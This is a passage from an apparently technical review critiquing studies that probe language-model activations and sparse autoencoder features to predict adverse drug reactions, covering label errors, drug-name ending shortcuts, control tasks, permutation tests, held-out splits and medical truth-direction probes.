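The choice of layer made little difference. Layer 20 differed from layers 9 and 31 (p = 0.016 for each), but the scores overlapped heavily and the researchers saw no practical reason to prefer one layer. If the test treated the 50 cross-validation scores as independent, these p-values are too low, because the training sets overlap.

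The researchers also trained small neural networks on the raw activations after every layer. Their scores rose substantially over the first nine layers, then levelled off, and became erratic in the last few. Early layers combine the fragments of a drug's name, so the rise may reflect the model identifying the drug. That would fit the idea that the layers make drug information easier to use, but better name recognition would not in itself show that the model encodes the drug's effects.

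### Label errors and the score

The 17% of doubtful negative controls put these results in an interesting light. Suppose that 17% of the negatives for an outcome really do cause it, and that a perfect probe ranks every drug that causes the outcome above every drug that does not. Against a mislabelled negative, a positive control would win only half the time, so the AUROC would be

0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.915

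Three of the four probes scored higher than this hypothetical perfect probe. Some of the 40 doubtful pairs may be correct, and the errors may be concentrated in one outcome. If only the 21 pairs that broke the list's own rules are wrong, the ceiling rises to about 0.955, close to the probes' scores.

But a probe could also score well above 0.915 on this list if it ranked drugs by how much people have written about the harm. The doubtful negatives tend to have thin evidence, such as a case report or two, while many positives are textbook examples, so this ranking would put the doubtful pairs between the other negatives and the well-known positives. Language models learn from text, so they are likely to be better at this kind of ranking than at judging cause and effect. The list cannot separate the two abilities because Ryan's team drew its labels from the literature.

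Counting articles, without any language model, also performs well on this list. Winnenburg and Shah used the subject terms that librarians assign to papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. For each drug, they tested whether papers about it carried the term for an adverse event more often than expected. When applied to single drugs, their best method found 71% of the positive controls, and 92% of the pairs it flagged were positive controls. These figures can't be converted into an AUROC, so it's unclear whether the probe is better. Scoring both methods on the same drugs would be useful, because a probe that only matches article counts would add little for a safety team.

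### No reaction in the input

The input was only a drug's name, so all four classifiers received the same vector for ibuprofen at a given layer, and only their training labels differed. The link to bleeding could therefore come from the labels, as in the earlier example of ibuprofen and naproxen, with the model contributing only similar vectors for similar drugs.

The feature these drugs share might not be specific to bleeding. The studies that Ryan and colleagues cite link anti-inflammatory painkillers with bleeding, kidney injury and heart attack, so a feature that is active for such painkillers would help predict three of the four outcomes. A feature that is active for drugs with many warnings of any kind would help too. A simple test would be to use the bleeding probe to rank drugs it was not trained on, then score that ranking against the kidney labels. If the AUROC stayed near 0.95,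 the probe would be detecting something like "risky drug", with no information about which organ is at risk.

It would also help to use a different reference set, such as the one in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014). Its negative controls recombine the drugs and events from its positive controls. Every drug on the list therefore causes some harm, so a general measure of risk is of little use, and a probe has to predict which harm. The positive controls come from changes to drug labels, such as new warnings, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each change is dated, so researchers can test a method on reactions that became official only after its data ended. Berkowitz and colleagues end their paper with the hope that the features could reveal reactions experts have not yet recognised. The features have so far recovered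 only known reactions, and the dated controls would allow a much better test of that hope.

### What the selected features respond to

Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because people can inspect the features a classifier uses. Berkowitz and colleagues inspected them using descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features. In what they call a brief manual annotation, only 46.6% of the selected features were at least somewhat related to science. One feature in the kidney model had the description "references to footwear or ankle attributes". They speculate that it reflects conditions that affect mobility or circulation, and that these are relevant to kidney health.

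This is possible, and swollen ankles are in fact a common sign of kidney disease. But it is easy to come up with such a story after the fact, and chance alone would produce features like this. Consider a feature that has nothing to do with kidneys and happens to be active for exactly three of the 82 drugs in the kidney list. The probability that all three are positive controls is

(23 × 22 × 21) / (82 × 81 × 80) ≈ 0.02

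Out of 1,000 unrelated features of this kind, about 20 would be active only for drugs that harm the kidneys. These would appear to be excellent predictors, and the L1 penalty does not separate them from real ones.

As with the random vectors earlier, accidental fits cannot produce an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out drugs, as long as the classifier selects its features afresh in each round of cross-validation, using only the training drugs. Having 131,072 features for roughly 100 drugs mostly undermines the explanation of the score rather than the score itself. With so many features, a slightly different set of drugs could also lead the classifier to select quite different ones.

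The footwear feature's description may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They also found features that really were irrelevant, such as the best one for picking out headlines from the Obama years (AUROC 0.782), which was active on strings of numbers. One can't tell from the description alone whether the footwear feature is mislabeled or irrelevant. To find out, one could first look up the drugs for which it is active, then remove it and see whether the held-out score falls.

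### Whether the autoencoder helps

Berkowitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the classifiers on autoencoder features and the small neural networks on raw activations. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder loses little of the relevant information. That reading is generous, because with so few drugs, a fairly large difference could go undetected. The neural networks were also a weak baseline. Each had only one layer of 10 artificial neurons, but that still meant about 36,000 trainable weights for fewer than 100 drugs. Logistic regression on the raw activations would be the obvious comparison, but the paper's main text does not report one. Without it, it is unclear whether the high scores required an autoencoder.

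Kantamneni and colleagues ran that comparison on a much larger scale and on general topics. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, the base version of the model in the drug study, again with autoencoders from Gemma Scope, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared autoencoder probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks on the activations.

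To keep the comparison fair, they asked what a researcher who already has the five ordinary methods would gain from adding autoencoder probes. For each task, she picks the method that does best on validation data, and only that method's test score counts. With plenty of balanced training data, she would pick an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average test score would fall slightly.

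Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, with 5% to 95% positive labels, and with up to half the training labels wrong. The autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions, although there was reason to expect more benefit from them when data are poor, because a handful of meaningful features might protect a probe from fitting noise. The drug study closely resembles two of the conditions, since it has only a few dozen drugs per outcome and its negative labels are doubtful.

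They did even worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the sentences were translated into French, where it failed to respond to the phrase. Removing features with irrelevant descriptions raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, far less than the change of data had lowered it.

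Pooling across tokens, as in the drug study, made autoencoder probes look better against ordinary methods, but much of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token of a text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum of each feature over all tokens, on 60 of the tasks, the share rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary methods were still using only the last token. The researchers then let the ordinary methods combine tokens too, by training a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7%.

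Kantamneni and colleagues do, however, mention a 2025 paper by Gallifant and colleagues in which autoencoder probes, with pooling and several other changes, beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks. The ordinary probes in that paper used a single token, so the same objection may apply. None of the 113 tasks was about adverse drug reactions, and autoencoders could be more useful for those. But I would need a direct comparison to believe that, and the drug study doesn't contain one.

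Autoencoders may be more useful for finding errors in the data. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that often disagreed with the labels, and many of those sentences did look mislabelled. The majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression on raw activations could also help find such sentences, but on the mislabelled ones the single feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A drug safety team could similarly start by checking the negative controls that a probe scores as dangerous, since some may be errors in the list.

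### Predicting side effects from BERT vectors

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Drug–Side Effect Relationships From Parametric Knowledge Embedded in Biomedical BERT Models*, took a different route to a similar goal. They used older and smaller models from the BERT family and trained no classifier. Their starting point was SIDER, a database of side effects, from which they took 158,096 known pairs of a drug and a side effect. They then obtained a vector for the name of each drug and each side effect and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

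cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They combined the similarities with the table of known pairs to compute a relation score for each of 8,235,435 possible pairs. Unlike the probes on Gemma, this method uses a vector for the side effect as well as one for the drug, and it covers thousands of side effects instead of four.

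The best model, a version of BioBERT (BERT with extra training on biomedical text), reached an AUROC of 0.915. The original BERT reached 0.857, and Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, reached 0.848. Biomedical training therefore seems to help, but most of the performance was possible without it, and even without a model that uses context.

The 0.915 is not comparable with the scores of Berkowitz and colleagues. According to the abstract, the same 158,096 pairs were used both to compute the relation scores and to evaluate them, which is close to testing a probe on its training data. SIDER also has no negative controls, so a pair missing from it may be harmless or just unreported. Only about 2% of the possible pairs are known. Nausea and headache appear on the labels of many drugs, so a method could score well by ranking common side effects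 above rare ones, whatever the drug.

The outside checks are more informative. Jeon and colleagues compared their predictions with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and found a clear association (odds ratio 4.83). These reports record suspected reactions, and common side effects would be frequent in them too, so the association doesn't fully answer the objection. They also searched the literature for some predicted pairs that SIDER lacks and found studies from after 2016 that reported them. A few confirmed cases are little evidence of how many other predictions are wrong, but the search at least tested the predictions on reactions missing from SIDER.

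## Checking whether the probe reads drug names and classes instead of reactions

Ibuprofen, ketoprofen and flurbiprofen belong to one chemical family of painkillers, and they can all cause bleeding for much the same reason. They share the ending "-profen" because the World Health Organization's naming system gives related medicines a common part, usually at the end of the name, to show their class. A classifier that has learned to link "-profen" with bleeding will therefore be right about most new -profen drugs, whether it works on a language model's activations or only on the letters of the name.

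Whether this counts as pharmacological knowledge depends on why the model represents the drugs similarly. Naproxen is in the same class as ibuprofen but has a different ending. If a probe trained on the -profens also gives naproxen a high score, the model has probably learned from text that the drugs are similar, which is knowledge about drug classes. If the score depends only on the last few letters of the name, the probe is using a spelling shortcut, and a list of endings would work just as well.

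Drugs in the same class can cause different reactions. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, came off the US market in 2000 because it caused liver failure. Pioglitazone and rosiglitazone have names with the same ending and work in a similar way, but they are much safer for the liver. A probe that only recognised the class would score all three alike. Safety teams also infer a new drug's reactions from its class, so it is reasonable for a probe to do the same, but the teams usually know the class already and don't need a language model to find it.

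### Invented drug names

Mo and colleagues measured how much language models rely on the endings of drug names by inventing names with few other clues. They started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 standard name parts, each with an example drug and a definition of its class, and dropped two irregular examples. For each of the remaining 653 drugs, they made up two names of similar length that shared an invented beginning. One kept the drug's real ending, as in "dimicillin", and the other had an invented ending, as in "dimiglimto". They searched Google to check that the names with real endings did not belong to existing drugs.

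Ten models, from MedGemma with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Flash, completed two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the model was given a name and chose between the definition that fits its ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, it answered questions such as whether the drug was effective for a certain condition. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the answer treated the drug as real. Its judgments matched human labels in 92.3% of 300 cases.

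A real ending made the models more likely to choose the matching definition and to discuss the drug as if it existed. This effect was stronger in larger models in the multiple-choice task. Two medically trained models, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, did worst on the open-ended questions and often accepted even names like "dimiglimto". Asking models to reason before answering made them more cautious about invented drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones. Mo and colleagues are inconsistent about how reliable the effect is. They report in their main text that few endings had a stable effect across ten invented beginnings, but in their appendix they describe stable effects as widespread in one of the two models tested.

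Invented names show that an ending can be enough, but not that a model relies on it for real drugs. For that, the researchers swapped the two parts of each real name separately. Take ampicillin, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition. Write R for a real part and N for an invented one, so that p_RR belongs to "ampicillin", p_NR to "dimicillin", p_RN to "ampiglimto" and p_NN to "dimiglimto". Then:

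ending score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

beginning score = (p_RN − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

whole-name score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

The scores add up to 1. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ending score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the other two are 0.125 each, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of this drug comes from the ending. Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten invented versions and sorted the drugs by their highest score. They recorded no signal if the real name did not reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 compared with the fully invented name. For the open-ended task, p was the probability of answering "Yes".

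| Model and task | Ending | Whole name | No signal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 | 40 |
| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 242 | 55 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 334 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 258 | 98 |
| Meditron3-7B, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 474 | 43 |

Among the drugs with a signal, the ending dominated for about half in the multiple-choice task and about a quarter in the open-ended one. That is less than the abstract's "often" might suggest, but still a lot of drugs. The ending is also a good guide to class. Qwen named the correct class for 80% of the drugs in the ending group and 79% of those in the whole-name group. A test of class membership could therefore give the same result whether the model has learned about the drug itself or relies only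 on its ending.

Drugs that appeared more often in OLMo's training text tended to have higher whole-name scores, and in the multiple-choice task the model tended to rely more on the name's ending for rarer drugs. The correlations are weak, about 0.2 in magnitude. If they also hold for reactions, a probe would rely on endings most for little-studied drugs, the ones a safety team most needs help with.

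The shortcut can lead to wrong statements about harm. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works, and listed increased blood pressure among its side effects. The models' explanations rarely mention the shortcut. When Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their choices for 70 real drugs in the ending group, the models picked the right definition for 51 to 65 of them and mentioned the ending in at most three cases. OLMo mentioned the ending more often for invented names, in 12 of its 26 matching answers.

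The same swaps would work on a probe for adverse reactions. One could compare its score for ibuprofen with its scores for several invented -profen names. If the scores were about equal, the probe would be responding to the ending. The Gemma 2 probes of Berkowitz and colleagues, which take only a drug's name as input, would be easy to test this way.

### Where endings affect the answer

Activation patching is a method for finding where in a model some information affects the output. Researchers first run the model on a clean prompt and save the activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the answer moves towards the clean answer, the saved activation carried something that the model uses.

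Mo and colleagues used clean and corrupted prompts in which the drug names differed only in their endings, such as "dimicillin" and "dimiglimto". Their 168 sets of names covered 56 endings, and all versions of a name had the same number of tokens so that positions matched. In OLMo and Qwen, patching had a strong effect at the last token of the name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. In Meditron, patching the last name token at layer 4, the most effective layer for that token, raised the probability of the matching definition by 0.18. Patching the first name token raised it by less than 0.01 at every layer, and patching the end of the prompt at layer 25 raised it by 0.27.

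The early effect at the end of the name is not very surprising, because the two names differ there and patching restores the real ending. The later effect shows that the information then moves to where the model produces its answer. Restoring a real beginning instead had much less effect.

For drugs in the ending group, patching in activations from the full real name had only slightly more effect than patching in those from an invented name with the real ending. This is partly because the researchers put drugs in this group when the two names gave similar answers. But that sorting didn't guarantee that the effects would already match in the early layers.

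They also trained a single direction in OLMo's activations to control whether the model accepted an invented name. Moving the activations at layer 8 along this direction changed 84% of answers from the definition that matched the name's ending to "non-existent drug". Moving them the opposite way changed 76% of "non-existent drug" answers to the matching definition. A random direction had almost no effect. Information from the ending is therefore available in linear form fairly early in the model, so a linear probe could easily pick it up.

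### Eighty drugs and two endings

Suppose a reference set contains 20 drugs that cause a reaction and 60 that do not. Eight of the 20 have names with the same ending, another eight share a second ending, and each of the other drugs in the set has an ending of its own. A classifier that uses no language model gives a drug a score of 1 if its ending appeared in training on a drug that causes the reaction, and 0 otherwise.

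With a random split, the training set will almost always contain some drugs with each ending, so the classifier gives all 16 a score of 1. There are 20 × 60 = 1,200 pairs of a positive and a negative drug. The positive drug wins in 16 × 60 = 960 of them, and the other 240 are ties, which count as half:

AUROC = (960 + 120) / 1,200 = 0.90

If all the drugs with one ending are in the test set and none are in training, the classifier has not learned that ending and gives those drugs 0, the same as the harmless ones. Every pair is then a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same happens if both endings are held out together.

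This classifier reaches 0.90, which would be a high score for a probe, by using the endings of drug names and nothing from the language model. A probe on activations could reach the same score in the same way, because the tokens of a name also reveal its ending. The score on the random split therefore can't show whether the probe reads name endings or knowledge of the reaction.

### A class as a fixed phrase

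Khwaja and colleagues studied drug classes directly, and their results show how names can affect a probe even when no individual drug is involved. They asked models which of two compounds belongs to a given class. BioMistral-7B and Gemma 3 4B both got 86% right, a little below the Llama-based models, while the older BioGPT got 60%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers drew the wrong option at random, so some questions were easier than a choice between similar drugs. In one, the model had to decide whether ergotamine or Araldite, an epoxy resin, is a vasoconstrictor.

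For activation patching, they changed the class in the question but kept the two options. The clean prompt asked for a vasoconstrictor and the other for a bronchoconstrictor, so that the correct answer switched from ergotamine to Araldite. They measured the effect as

effect = (LD_patched − LD_changed) / (LD_clean − LD_changed)

LD is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the clean prompt's correct answer minus its raw score for the other option. An effect of 0 means patching did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's LD. If LD is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the changed run and 1.8 after patching, the effect is 3.8/5 = 0.76.

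Patching the MLP block of a single layer had very little effect, so Khwaja and colleagues patched about ten neighbouring layers at a time. The average maximum effect was 0.76 for the class-name tokens and 0.80 for the final prompt token. The effects for the class name came from early layers and were strongest at its middle tokens. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that early layers play a key role in storing knowledge of drug groups.

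Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish drugs that activate alpha-adrenergic receptors from drugs that block them, and central nervous system stimulants from depressants. They wrote 300 prompts per class and summed the activations over the tokens of the class name. These probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 even on the embedding layer, before later layers had processed the prompt. They interpret this as a sign that the embeddings already contain pharmacological meaning.

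The design suggests a simpler explanation, which is not in the paper. In the example prompts, each class has one fixed name, such as "central nervous system stimulants", and only the wording around it and its position vary. Embeddings don't vary with context, so the sum over the name is identical in all 300 prompts for a class, and the 600 examples reduce to two points, one for each class. A line can separate any two distinct points, so the probe would do equally well with "red bicycles" and "green bicycles". Cross-validation doesn't help, because the test set consists of exact copies of the training examples.

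The scores for single tokens support this explanation. Suppose the tokenizer splits "depressants" into "depress" and "ants", and "stimulants" into "stim", "ul" and "ants". The two class names then have five and six tokens, and four of the tokens ("central", "nervous", "system" and "ants") occur in both. A probe on the embedding of a shared token cannot tell which class name it came from. When we draw one token from each name, both are shared with probability 4/5 × 4/6 = 8/15, and the probe can only guess. It can rank every other pair correctly, so the best possible score is

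AUROC = 1 − ½ × 8/15 = 0.7333

The paper reports exactly 0.7333 for Llama in both training and testing, with no variation between folds. The assumed token split might be wrong, but that would be quite a coincidence. OpenBioLLM scores 0.769 in training and 0.742 in testing, so something else must have varied in that model's data.

Patching the class name has a similar problem, because the two prompts differ only in that name. Copying its early activations from the clean run effectively restores the clean question, so a model that answers that question correctly should tend to give the clean answer. The effect of 0.76 shows that the model uses the class name, but not where it stores the knowledge that ergotamine is a vasoconstrictor. Patching the tokens of "ergotamine" would be more relevant to finding that knowledge.

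The probes would be a much better test if each class had many names and the test used names missing from the training set. Training on some drugs of each class and testing on others would be better still. Khwaja and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only drug groups and that individual drugs still need to be tested.

### Control tasks

A control task is a task with random labels that shows how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for grammar. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict the part of speech of each word from 45 categories. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorizing its label. They defined

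selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only slightly better at grammar but much better at memorizing. Cutting it to ten hidden units reduced its control score to 80.6% and barely lowered its score on the real task.

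Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. Drug probes may likewise do well on early layers because the spelling of the name is still easy to extract there.

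This control doesn't work for a list in which each drug appears once. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can learn a control label only for words that occur in its training set. A random label for a held-out drug is unpredictable, so the control AUROC will be about 0.5 for any probe, and the selectivity will be the real AUROC minus 0.5. The endings classifier above would get a selectivity of 0.40 and appear to pass, because giving each drug its own random label also destroys the link between the labels and the endings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property, which is too strong an inference for drugs.

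A better control would assign one random label to each drug class instead of each drug. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for another problem. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

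For drugs, class would take the place of position. If all the drugs in a class were given the same random label, a high control score would show that the probe can recognise classes well enough to label new members. This would make it a serious possibility that the probe also relied on class for the real labels, though it wouldn't prove it. If the control score stayed near 0.5 on classes with several members, class recognition would be an unlikely explanation for a high score on the real labels.

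Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because random labels make the task unnatural, and a pure memorizer solves it best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. These are good reasons not to rely on selectivity alone, but choosing what to randomise is the more practical problem for drug studies.

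### Baselines from the text

The most direct check for endings is to train the same kind of classifier without the language model. One can run logistic regression on each name's letter fragments, with a marker for the end of the name, using the same training and test drugs. For "ibuprofen", the fragments would include "prof", "ofen" and "fen" at the end. In the example with 80 drugs, this baseline should score close to 0.90, so a probe that scored 0.90 would add nothing. Tayebi Arasteh's study of evidence grades also includes word-level controls.

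The embedding layer is a useful second baseline. Its vectors are fixed, but the model learned them from text, so a token such as "cillin" may have a vector close to those of words about infection. A probe that beats the letter-fragment baseline but not the embedding baseline relies on something the model learned in training, but probably only the meaning of parts of names. In Khwaja and colleagues' experiments, the embedding layer scored 1.0, so no later layer could do better.

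Another useful check is to train a classifier on each drug's official class, taken from a reference work. Suppose a classifier trained on the letters of the drug names scores 0.80, while the class-based classifier and the probe both score 0.90. This would suggest that the model encodes which drugs belong together even when their names do not show it, as with naproxen and ibuprofen. It would not be evidence that the model encodes which drugs in a class are more dangerous than others. The probe would have to outscore the class-based classifier to provide that evidence.

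The difference in AUROC between the two classifiers needs to be fairly large to be informative. With 20 positive and 60 negative drugs, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference between 0.90 and 0.93 could easily be due to chance. Testing both classifiers on the same drugs makes the comparison more precise, but the small number of drugs still limits that precision.

### Holding out classes and structures

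A baseline shows what the names can predict, but a probe might combine endings with other information. Researchers can limit what the probe can use by keeping all drugs with the same ending, class, or chemical core on one side of the train-test split. Splitting by ending is the weakest of these options, since naproxen could stay in the training set while the -profens, which belong to the same class, are in the test set. If the score falls when endings are held out, the probe probably relied on them. A further fall when whole classes are held out suggests that it also relied on knowledge of the class.

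A low score on held-out classes is hard to interpret. Ibuprofen can cause bleeding by damaging the stomach lining, and warfarin can cause it by preventing clots. A model could encode these two facts differently, so a probe trained only on painkillers might miss warfarin even though the model encodes its bleeding risk. A high score would be much stronger evidence, because the probe would have found something the two classes share. That could be the bleeding itself, though it could still be the general signal for risky drugs discussed earlier. The number of classes matters more than the number of drugs. If 24 positive drugs fall into six classes, the test is closer to six independent cases than to 24.

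Studies based on the side-effect database SIDER show how much the split can matter. *PromptSE* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is not a probe study, predicted links between 1,020 drugs and 5,599 side effects using SIDER and the drug database DrugBank. A language model wrote a description of each side effect, BioBERT turned the description into a vector, and a neural network combined that vector with information about the drug's molecular structure.

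Splitting the data by drug and side effect pair, so that the same drug could appear in training and testing with different side effects, gave an AUROC of 0.963. Holding out whole drugs lowered the AUROC to 0.896. It also lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when positives are rare, from 0.688 to 0.384. Guessing would give about 0.02 on that measure, since only 2.34% of the pairs are known side effects.

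The AUROC of 0.896 is still high, but a version with no information about the drugs' structure reached 0.889 on the same unseen drugs. That version can barely distinguish one new drug from another, so its score should mostly reflect how common each side effect is. The study of BERT vectors has the same weakness. Computing a separate AUROC for each reaction avoids this problem because the reaction's frequency is then the same for every drug compared.

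In *M2LLM*, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a stricter split on SIDER, placing drugs with different chemical cores in the training, validation and test sets. The 27 tasks cover broad groups of side effects, such as eye disorders. M2LLM's average AUROC was between 0.614 and 0.637, depending on the language model, while a standard random forest using only a list of chemical fragments scored 0.626. For liver and bile disorders, M2LLM's scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.63.

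These numbers are far below the 0.9 or higher reached by probes on drug names, but the two are not directly comparable. Ju and colleagues gave the models a molecule's structure as a string of symbols, plus questions about it, instead of the drug's name. A model trained on many texts about ibuprofen may not identify it from that string. They also trained a neural network rather than a linear probe, using a mixture of activations and rules written by language models. They did not report a random split, so their results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from holding out structures. Running a name-based probe on held-out structures would separate these effects.

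### Permutation tests

A permutation test, which compares the real score with scores on shuffled labels, guards against luck, but a shortcut isn't luck. In the example with 80 drugs, the endings classifier scores 0.90 because all 16 drugs with the two endings are positive. If the 20 positive labels were dealt out at random, the chance of this would be

C(64, 4) / C(80, 20) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drugs from n. The shortcut would pass the test with a spectacular p-value, because the link between ending and reaction is real.

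Researchers also have to shuffle the right units. In the experiment with two class names, shuffling the labels of the 600 prompts would give identical vectors different labels. The shuffled scores would be close to 0.5, and the real score of 1.0 would look highly significant. But the prompts contain only two distinct phrases, so all prompts with the same phrase should share a label. The only possible change is then to swap the two labels, and the probe would still score 1.0, so the correct p-value is 1.

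Shuffling labels only within each drug class comes closer to testing whether the probe reads reactions. Each class keeps the same number of positive labels, so a probe that recognises classes keeps its advantage in the shuffled data. The endings classifier would score 0.90 after every shuffle, and its p-value would again be 1. A probe that could distinguish troglitazone from safer drugs in its class would lose accuracy after shuffling, which the test could detect.

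Only classes that contain both positive and negative drugs contribute to such a test, and the labels in those classes may be the least reliable. In the reference set used with Gemma 2, the fluoroquinolones are a mixed class for liver injury only because gatifloxacin is labeled negative, and that label is doubtful. A better test would need pairs of closely related drugs with a well-established difference in risk, such as troglitazone and pioglitazone.

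## Testing the probe on new wording, specialties and question sets

A probe trained on drug names needs a new list of labelled drugs for every reaction. A more general approach is to give the model a whole statement, such as "ibuprofen can cause gastrointestinal bleeding", and train the probe to predict whether the statement is correct. The input then names the reaction as well as the drug, so a single probe could in principle check statements about any reaction, dose or diagnosis.

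This works only if correct statements differ from incorrect ones in the same way across subjects, which is the idea of a truth direction. The simplest estimate of such a direction is the difference between two averages:

t = μ_true − μ_false

Here μ_true is the mean activation for the true statements in the training set and μ_false is the mean for the false ones. For a new statement with activation h, the score t · h should be higher if the statement is true. The weights of a logistic-regression probe define a direction in the same way. As the example with random vectors showed, some direction will separate almost any small training set. A direction is more interesting if it also separates true from false statements with wording and subjects that were not in the training set.

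### One fact in four styles

To test this claim, Mishra and colleagues tried to change one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, for a total of 4,000 texts. The textbook version of one question contains the phrase "most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure". The patient version begins "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure", the clinical note reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?", and the colloquial version ends in "lol".

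The researchers gave each text to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They took the activation at the last token of the question, before the model generated anything, and trained a logistic-regression probe on 400 facts in textbook style. They tested it on the other 100 facts in all four styles, so each test had 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

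For the specialty test, they trained new probes on some fields of medicine and tested them on others. They also tested the MedQA probe, without retraining, on 500 medical questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 500 from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Test | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style (as in training) | 0.775 | – |
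| Patient style | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Colloquial style | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| New specialties | 0.753 | 0.031 (from 0.784) |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues report a mean loss of 0.095 across the three new styles. The figures in the table give a mean of 0.090, apparently because the paper combines two extractions of the activations. When Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 100 facts instead of Claude, the loss was 0.079, so the loss does not seem specific to Claude's prose. With shuffled training labels, the probe scored 0.488 on average, close to guessing.

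The researchers conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to style and specialty but fails under some changes of question set. However, the rows of the table are not quite comparable, because the researchers chose layers in two ways. For the styles, they used the test cases to pick the best layer for each model and style. For MMLU-medical and MedMCQA, they kept the layer that had worked best on textbook MedQA. Keeping one layer is more realistic, since a hospital that installed a probe could not pick a new layer each time a user wrote differently. With the layer fixed, the mean loss across styles rises to 0.160, more than the loss on MMLU-medical.

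Broader training data can reduce this loss. At a fixed layer, a probe trained on a mixture of all four styles scored 0.061 higher on the three non-textbook styles than one trained on textbook style alone, and at most 0.033 lower on textbook questions.

### Specialties and rare diseases

Mishra and colleagues used existing labels to sort 351 of the 500 facts into 15 specialties. They trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight, repeating this for five random divisions. The mean loss in AUROC was small, at 0.031, but results for single models and divisions ranged from a loss of 0.120 to a gain of 0.058. The specialties also differed in difficulty, with a mean AUROC of 0.859 for kidney medicine and 0.710 for rheumatology. This may be because kidney questions use distinctive terms such as creatinine, while joint pain and fatigue fit many diagnoses.

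The probe did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of model and question style, although models are trained on less text about rare diseases. For Qwen on patient-style questions, the AUROC was 0.880 for rare diseases and 0.748 for common ones. Mishra and colleagues suggest that rare diseases have distinctive vocabulary, which may make right and wrong answers easier to separate.

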